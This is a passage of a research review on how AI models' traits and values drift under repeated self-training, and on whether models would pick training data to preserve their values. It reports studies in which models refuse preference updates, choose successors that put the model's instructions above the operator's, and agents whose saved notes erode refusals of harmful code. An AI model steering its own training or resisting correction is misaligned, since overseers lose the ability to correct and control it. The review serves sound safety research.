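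The starting text made little difference to the final result, as expected from the theorem. A second chain began with artificially regular text that had a structure score of 0.52 and finished at 0.33. But under the theorem, chains converge on the learners' prior, which the experiment didn't measure separately. General deterioration could instead have brought both chains down to a similar level. Guo and colleagues call the match between language models and the theory a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

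### Seven implanted traits

The most direct test of whether a model's character survives repeated self-training is by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- mystical bliss
- superstitious belief in luck
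- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, which here included giving people reckless advice

Each model then produced the training data for the next. After every round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait and how coherent they were. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

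| Training method | What each new model learned from | Where each round started | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat | The previous model's answers to requests for advice | Original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Free-form text by the previous model | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Preference training (DPO), continued | Pairs that favoured the latest model's answer over the original model's | Previous model | Grew under a wide range of settings |
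| Preference training (DPO), restarted | The same kind of pairs | Original model | Almost never grew |

With enough data, traits could last a long time under supervised fine-tuning. Bliss, for example, stayed at about the same level for at least 20 rounds. Traits rarely grew stronger, and their growth was easily disrupted. Belief in luck grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and later models on 30 or 40, but when the first model was trained on 26, the belief had almost vanished by the sixth round. The researchers repeated the run with growth ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices, and never reproduced the growth. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. When the researchers retrained the first model too, none of the runs they repeated showed the original growth.

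Growth in the document trials was somewhat more robust, since it sometimes persisted when the training settings changed. But in the two clearest cases, bliss and misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it occurred with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

The 15-point threshold keeps random variation from counting as amplification, but it would miss slow growth. A trait that gained 2 points a round would reach the threshold only in the eighth round, and one that started at 90 never could. Each trait's score also rests on just 12 questions and one model's judgement. The results are good evidence that implanted traits aren't routinely amplified, but weaker evidence that they never grow slowly.

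### Why it matters where each round starts

In the preference training, every pair of answers taught the model to be more like its latest version and less like the original. This pushes the model in a direction without setting a target for it to reach, which makes the starting point matter a lot. A simple calculation, not fitted to these experiments, illustrates why.

Let d be how much stronger a trait is in the latest model than in the original, and suppose one round of preference training pushes a model by k × d in the trait's direction. If training continues from the latest model, the push adds to what is already there:

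next d = d + k × d = (1 + k) × d

If training restarts from the original model, where the difference is 0, only the push remains:

next d = k × d

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| Restarted, k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Identical training data can thus make a trait grow fivefold or nearly erase it. In a restarted chain, the trait grows only if k is above 1, which would take very heavy training in each round. This fits the one exception Roe and colleagues found. Their restarted models showed growth only with a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed constant through each round, and even then the growth stopped after the second round.

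As a safeguard, developers could limit how many rounds of preference training they stack before restarting from an earlier version of the model. But a restart also discards anything useful learned in those rounds, unless the model relearns it from the new data.

When training amplified a trait, the model usually became less coherent. In one supervised run, the score for belief in luck rose almost to its maximum, but by then the answers were mostly rows of lucky emojis. Developers would notice a model like that long before releasing it. The damage from continued preference training was less visible, because coherence scores stayed fairly high even as sentences shrank to short, repetitive fragments. It was the only method in the study that could make a model much more biased while it still seemed to work. Filtering for quality might make an amplified trait even harder to notice, by removing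 the garbled answers and keeping the fluent ones that show the trait, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Biases that did grow

Political bias grew steadily in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article, and these became the training data for the next generation. A classifier judged 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning before this training and 53.7 per cent after training on the original news articles. The share peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation and then levelled off.

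The researchers also tried three countermeasures. One limited both the political shift and the loss of quality when the original articles were balanced, but it failed to stop political bias from growing when they were all centrist. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias can grow even when a model isn't collapsing, so the loss of coherence that Roe's team saw may not always give warning of this. However, the classifier was trained on real journalism and may be less reliable on the odder text of later generations.

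Gender stereotypes can grow too. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on short professional biographies it had written, then tested how well it identified the occupations of real men and women. When the model completed biographies that people had begun, and each round of training continued from the last, an index of the difference in accuracy between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The index had already reached 15.8 after the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed. With a different way of prompting, the index rose to 18.8 after two rounds but fell to 13.5 after five. Proskurina and colleagues report that bias also grew when each round restarted from an earlier model.

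These results conflict with Roe's less than they seem to. Proskurina's team counted rises of a few points, which were too small to meet Roe's threshold. The tendencies also had different origins. Roe's team added traits that the original models mostly lacked, so a chain returning to its prior would lose them. Such a chain would recover gender stereotypes and GPT-2's political leaning, because they came from pretraining.

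But that can't be the whole explanation, because both biases rose well above their level in the original model. GPT-2's biases may have grown partly because it generated text with a deterministic method, which gives the same text every time for the same prompt and favours the most probable wording. Like the learners who always pick the more probable belief, a model that generates text this way can turn a moderate leaning into a strong one.

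### When task success does the selecting

Both of those models learned from everything they wrote. If only the highest-scoring output is kept, the result depends on the scorer. When a model scores its own output, its scoring can become less accurate over time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked models to criticise and revise their own translations ten times, without any training. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 initially rated its translations from Yoruba about 8 points higher than a human judge did, and by the tenth revision about 15 points higher, although the translations hadn't measurably improved. Larger models overrated themselves less, and accurate feedback from outside reduced the problem.

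Many self-improving systems are scored on whether they complete a task. These systems are often agents, meaning language models that use tools such as a web browser or code editor for multi-step tasks. An agent can improve without any change to its parameters, by keeping notes on what worked and consulting them later.

Such notes can weaken an agent's safeguards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save notes on the strategies it learned. With access to these notes, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The underlying model did not change, so deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour.

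Safety also declined when models changed their own parameters. Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented programming tasks and trained on their own attempts to solve them. All were less safe afterwards, and when the team repeated the training for 200 steps, safety tended to fall as training continued. Training on a model's own attempts limits how much it forgets, but evidently doesn't protect behaviour that the training score doesn't measure. However, some of these models had only been pretrained, so they had few deliberate safeguards to lose.

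Even notes that contain nothing harmful can make a model carry out more harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), this happened to all seven models tested after they collected experience only from harmless tasks. In one experiment, the share of harmful web tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 51 per cent. When the same amount of other text was added to its instructions instead, the share was 38 per cent, so the rise was due to the content of the notes rather than their length.

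Zhao and colleagues found that most of the notes described how to get things done. An agent that only does harmless tasks has no reason to record a refusal. When the researchers let agents store refusals as well, the agents became safer but turned down some harmless requests.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows the selection in personal assistants that can rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. The assistants were told whether they had completed each task, but not how safely. Completion of later tasks rose from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. The assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching assistants that couldn't rewrite anything failed none. Many failures came from assistants turning a shortcut that suited one task into a general rule. For example, one assistant rewrote a tool to hide sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

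The contrast between 316 and 0 exaggerates the danger, because the researchers searched for tests that the self-improving assistant would fail and the ordinary one would pass. Across all 3,435 versions of the tests they tried, the self-improving assistant failed 32 per cent and the ordinary one failed 24 per cent. This comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures.

None of the agents in these cases chose experiences that matched their values. Selection favoured behaviour that finished the job, which cautious behaviour rarely does. Similarly, a firm that promotes accountants solely for closing deals can encourage fraud even if nobody there wants to.

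Memory without that kind of reward seems to change agents less. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), models played about 1,200 people with values taken from an international survey, and kept summaries of their discussions on topics such as retirement and trade unions. Only 2 to 7 per cent of the characters drifted from their values over repeated conversations, but more than half hadn't expressed their assigned values in the first place. Their stability may therefore reflect the models' own tendencies more than the assigned values.

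### The loop that runs through users

A model can also learn from its own output indirectly. People pick up opinions from chatbots, their conversations and ratings become training data, and the next model passes the same opinions on to more people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench existing beliefs until the alternatives almost disappear.

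Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone also gathers independent evidence. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁ relative to its own, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. The trouble is double counting. A user tells the AI something, hears it back as part of the AI's view, and treats it as fresh confirmation. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

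(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, independent evidence leads everyone to the truth, but above it, confidence reinforces itself and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold.

Whether real chatbots cross the threshold depends on how they combine opinions. An AI that treats the views of a million users as a million separate pieces of evidence crosses it easily. If the AI averages those views instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if users trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also assumes that the quantity in question has a true value. It explains how a group could become falsely certain of a fact, but applying it to values such as tradition or equality, where there may be no true answer, requires a further argument.

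The team also ran a simulation in which 100 agents held opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. But one small OpenAI model played every agent and the authority, and no new evidence came in, so the result could simply be iterated learning, in which a chain of identical learners settles at the prior they share.

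Qiu's team measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in people's own messages, using about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 real users had with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

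An update might change what people use a chatbot for, and so what they write about, without changing what they believe. For example, someone may stop asking about religion without any change in their faith. The researchers aren't certain why variety fell and call for randomised experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

If the loop is real, it could create the conditions under which Roe's team saw traits grow. Companies often update models using feedback from users, and users may consistently reward agreement or flattery. Continued preference training would then push each version further toward agreement or flattery. Restarting from the original model would stop the trait from compounding in the parameters, but if users' preferences had shifted in the meantime, the restarted model would learn the shifted preferences.

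## Would an AI choose training data that preserves its values?

In the experiments on repeated self-training, no model chose its data in order to stay the same. A more capable system might choose data because it expects that data to preserve its values.

People choose some things because they like them and others because of the effects they expect. The Fox viewers who went back to Fox after a month of CNN may have liked it more. The Amish fathers who kept their children out of high school did so because of how they expected it to change them. These two reasons can lead to different choices when something appealing is also likely to change the person. A devout student who enjoys atheist philosophers will keep reading them if she follows her tastes, but she may stop if she expects to lose her faith by reading them.

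A model is therefore protecting its values through its choice of data only if it expects the data to change it or its successor, and chooses differently because of that. A match between its values and its data is not enough to show this.

### Why an agent might steer its own training

Suppose an agent chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by its present values. If it can also predict that an experience would change those values, it has a reason to avoid the experience or look for others that offset it, because the changed agent would pursue something else and serve its present values less well. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument about survival, which he expected to be a useful subgoal for almost any objective.

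For example, an agent might value forests and expect to protect 100 hectares a year. A new batch of training data would make it 10 per cent more effective, but has a 20 per cent chance of making it indifferent to forests. With the new data, it can expect to protect only 0.8 × 110 = 88 hectares a year, so by its present values it should refuse. If the risk were below about 9 per cent, it should accept. The argument implies that an agent will count a change in its values as a disadvantage, not that it will resist all training.

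To choose training data that preserves its values, an AI needs to know that it is being trained and have some idea of how particular data will affect it. It must also care about what happens after training, because a model that cares only about getting the current answer right has no reason to protect its future values.

An agent with conflicting values might protect only some of them. A smoker who wants to be healthy may avoid other smokers, hoping to lose the desire for cigarettes. Similarly, an AI might choose data that strengthens the values that guide its planning and let its other values weaken, including some that its developers wanted it to keep.

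One objection is that values may drift because of everyday events that are too frequent or unpredictable to avoid. In the algebraic model of the value loop, the values of someone who perfectly controls half of their experience have a half-life of 13.5 years, compared with 6.6 years for someone who controls none of it. This control roughly doubles the half-life, but the values still drift. AI training is less continuous than a human life, however. Many models change only when developers train them on a particular dataset, so the choice of data could matter at a definite moment, and developers can inspect the dataset.

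Another objection is that an agent may welcome some changes. People take anger management courses because they want to react differently, and an AI that values helping people might seek out experience that makes it more helpful. It might also value corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It would then have a reason to leave its training to its developers, even if it expected them to change some of its other values.

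### Small preferences in data curation

In 2023 Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler set out a research agenda on AI systems that improve themselves or their successors. They expected improvements through data to be riskier than improvements to training algorithms, arguing that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, while a new architecture rarely favours one set of values over another. They compared this to people, whose values drift mostly because culture changes what they experience, not because evolution changes how their brains learn. Language models of the time were also much better at sorting data than at AI research, so self-improvement through data was likely to come first.

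Their main example is a model that cleans up its own training data by removing implausible texts. If the model is slightly biased against some group, it may find favourable texts about that group less plausible and remove more of them. The next model learns from what is left and becomes more biased. Pope expected any mild preference or belief to grow stronger in the same way, including attitudes to religions and political ideologies.

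A small bias can have a large effect even if it never grows. Suppose half the texts about a group are favourable and half hostile, and in each round the model wrongly discards 10 per cent of the remaining favourable ones. After ten rounds, 74 per cent of the texts left are hostile.

None of this requires a model to care about its future values, and the agenda treats deliberate steering as a separate problem. In 2023, the usual methods for improving data didn't involve telling the model that it was being trained. Pope warned that later systems might know they were being trained and use their influence to steer themselves towards their current preferences. The team planned to test how well models understand their own situation, and to automate the search for unexpected differences between a model's behaviour before and after training.

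Later experiments have tested parts of the agenda. The traits that Roe and colleagues implanted mostly persisted or faded, while political bias in GPT-2 grew. In both cases, however, the models learned from text they had written, rather than selecting from a larger collection by their own judgement. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study curation by users. They show mathematically that curation can amplify initial biases when a model trains only on its own selected output, and that mixing in enough outside data prevents this amplification.

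### Five ideas of what "I" means

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, came closer to testing a deliberate choice. They began by teaching models what the word "I" refers to when a language model uses it. There were five versions:

- the weights, meaning the model's exact parameter values
- the running instance, meaning one process and its current conversation
- the family, meaning the whole line of earlier and later models
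- the goal the model is pursuing
- the model's stable preferences

The training data for each version was 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is, what would count as the same model and what would end it. Hao and Ho excluded anything that expressed a desire, an intention or a value judgement, so no example taught a model to protect itself. They trained five open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each version separately, producing 25 trained models.

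They then asked each model to imagine preparing training data for its successor. The data came in six equal groups, each written by assistants with a different idea of what they were. Five groups matched the versions above, and the sixth defined the assistant as a model together with its tools. The model could leave the groups equal or raise one to half the data. They told the model that a larger share would make the successor more likely to adopt that group's idea of itself, without affecting the successor's performance, objectives or preferences.

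The table shows how often models raised each group, before and after learning to identify with it. The averages in the "before" column are this report's own calculations from the results for individual models.

| What the model learned that it is | Raised that group before training | Raised it after training | Lowest and highest model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0% | 77% | 47–94% |
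| Running instance | 6% | 69% | 22–98% |
| Family | 13% | 88% | 45–100% |
| Goal | 36% | 77% | 28–100% |
| Preferences | 4% | 67% | 26–87% |

A model choosing at random among the seven options would raise each group 14 per cent of the time. Before training, the models kept the groups equal in 33 per cent of answers and most often raised the goal group, so the rise for goals is smaller than it appears from the 77 per cent figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the lowest figure in every row, mainly because it often kept the groups equal.

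This is good evidence that a model's description of itself affects the training data it says it would choose. It is much weaker evidence that models would choose data to preserve their values, because the models were told that their successor's objectives and preferences wouldn't change. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on 1,200 examples to identify as its weights may treat the other descriptions as mistakes and choose the data that matches its own. Models that identified with the running instance also chose matching data in 69 per cent of answers, although by their own definition no successor could be the same individual.

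### Would the models pass on their preferences?

In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a model about to be retired without a backup decides whether its successor will have its current preferences or different ones. Models that identified with their preferences passed them on in 96 per cent of answers, but the same models had done so in 98 per cent before the training.

Hao and Ho interpret the answers in this scenario as a sign that models want to continue themselves, rather than merely spread a belief about what they are. But they also asked three of the models to configure an unrelated system's successor. Before training, these models kept the unrelated system's preferences in 88 to 100 per cent of answers, which looks more like a general habit of leaving a working configuration alone than an attempt to protect their own values. The scenario also gives no reason to think the different preferences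 would be better.

In a third scenario, the model decides whether to approve an update that would replace its preferences with others that meet the team's requirements equally well. Before training, each of the five models refused in at least 92 per cent of the answers that reached a decision, though gpt-oss rarely reached one. After the models were trained to identify with their preferences, four of the five refused about as often as before, and gpt-oss refused less. The main text reports a rise of 24 percentage points over the untrained models, but that figure matches a comparison with models trained to identify with something else.

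Self-conceptions had a clearer effect on who would control the successor. Before training, models chose a successor that takes its instructions from the operator in 96 per cent of answers. That fell to between 41 and 46 per cent among models that identified with their family, goal or preferences. In most of their other answers, these models chose to train the successor to see itself as their continuation, and in 8 to 17 per cent they chose one that would put their instructions above the operator's. Hao and Ho say that choosing a continuation goes against the operator's instruction, but the scenario leaves the decision to the model and doesn't include the operator's preference.

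All these answers are forced choices in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and trained no successor, so the study measures what they said they would do. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once and didn't test whether its idea of itself would last through further training.

### Do models favour themselves?

A model could end up with data like itself simply because it favours anything connected with itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In one task, a model wrote one of two names beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o matched its own name with pleasant words and Gemini's with unpleasant ones 98 per cent of the time.

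That preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where GPT-4o had no instructions telling it which model it was. It returned when they told GPT-4o its name and reversed when they told it that it was Gemini. The preference depended on the name the model was given rather than on anything particular to its parameters.

The assigned identity also affected practical judgements, such as ratings of job applicants who praised a particular AI model and of software built on one. Models favoured the option connected with their assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time, and telling them to be neutral barely reduced this. The differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but a model that sorts millions of texts could apply a small preference many times.

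This would be an unreliable way to preserve values, because a model told it was a competitor's product might favour the competitor's data. Lehr and colleagues also cite studies in which models prefer their own writing without being told who wrote it. Familiarity might explain this preference, or a model may write in a style it rates highly and then recognise that style. Better quality doesn't fully explain it. In either case, the model's choices would reflect its current tendencies without any plan to keep them.

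### Agents that rewrite their own values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave agents a direct chance to keep or change their values. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and repeatedly improved a program over 15 sessions. Each agent started with a short statement of values in its instruction file, based on one of the four broad groups of values in Schwartz's theory. For example, openness to change meant preferring bold changes to the program, and conservation meant reusing proven methods.

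In most runs the researchers kept the statement fixed. In a follow-up on one programming contest problem, they let agents edit the statement in every session. The table gives average final scores, where higher is better.

| Starting values | Statement fixed | Agent could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

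When agents could edit their values, the gap between openness and conservation shrank by about two-thirds. Openness kept about 22 per cent of its advantage over having no values, and conservation kept about 40 per cent of its disadvantage. In a preliminary reading, the researchers found that the statements had usually grown to several times their original length and become more specific to the task.

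So these agents didn't preserve the effects of the values they had been given. But the values were instructions in a file, and the model's parameters never changed. If Opus 5 had dispositions of its own, they could have pulled every version back towards the same behaviour, as a fixed disposition does in the value loop. The agents were also trying to improve their scores, so those with conservation values had a reason to abandon them. The scores also don't directly measure what the agents valued, since a long list of practical advice might have weakened the original statement's effect.

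### Reasoning about training

The models in Hao and Ho's study considered their successors because researchers asked them to. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), written for the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape later models. It apparently does this to protect goals it thinks its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

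### How much control do agents have over training data?

Reasoning of this kind matters more if the system also helps choose the data. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests how well an agent can improve a separate language model in several subject areas. The agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of datasets and models, inspects what it finds and decides what to add to the training data. After each round, it sees the new model's test scores, revises its principles for choosing data and decides whether to continue from the latest model or return to an earlier one. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, this last choice largely determined whether traits grew under preference training.

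The agent works within a set budget and training procedure, and test scores determine whether it succeeds. The training changes a different model, so it leaves the agent's own values as they are. An agent that picked data to pass on its values would usually score lower if that data taught the new model less. But when two datasets improve the scores equally, even a slight preference could decide which one the new model learns from.
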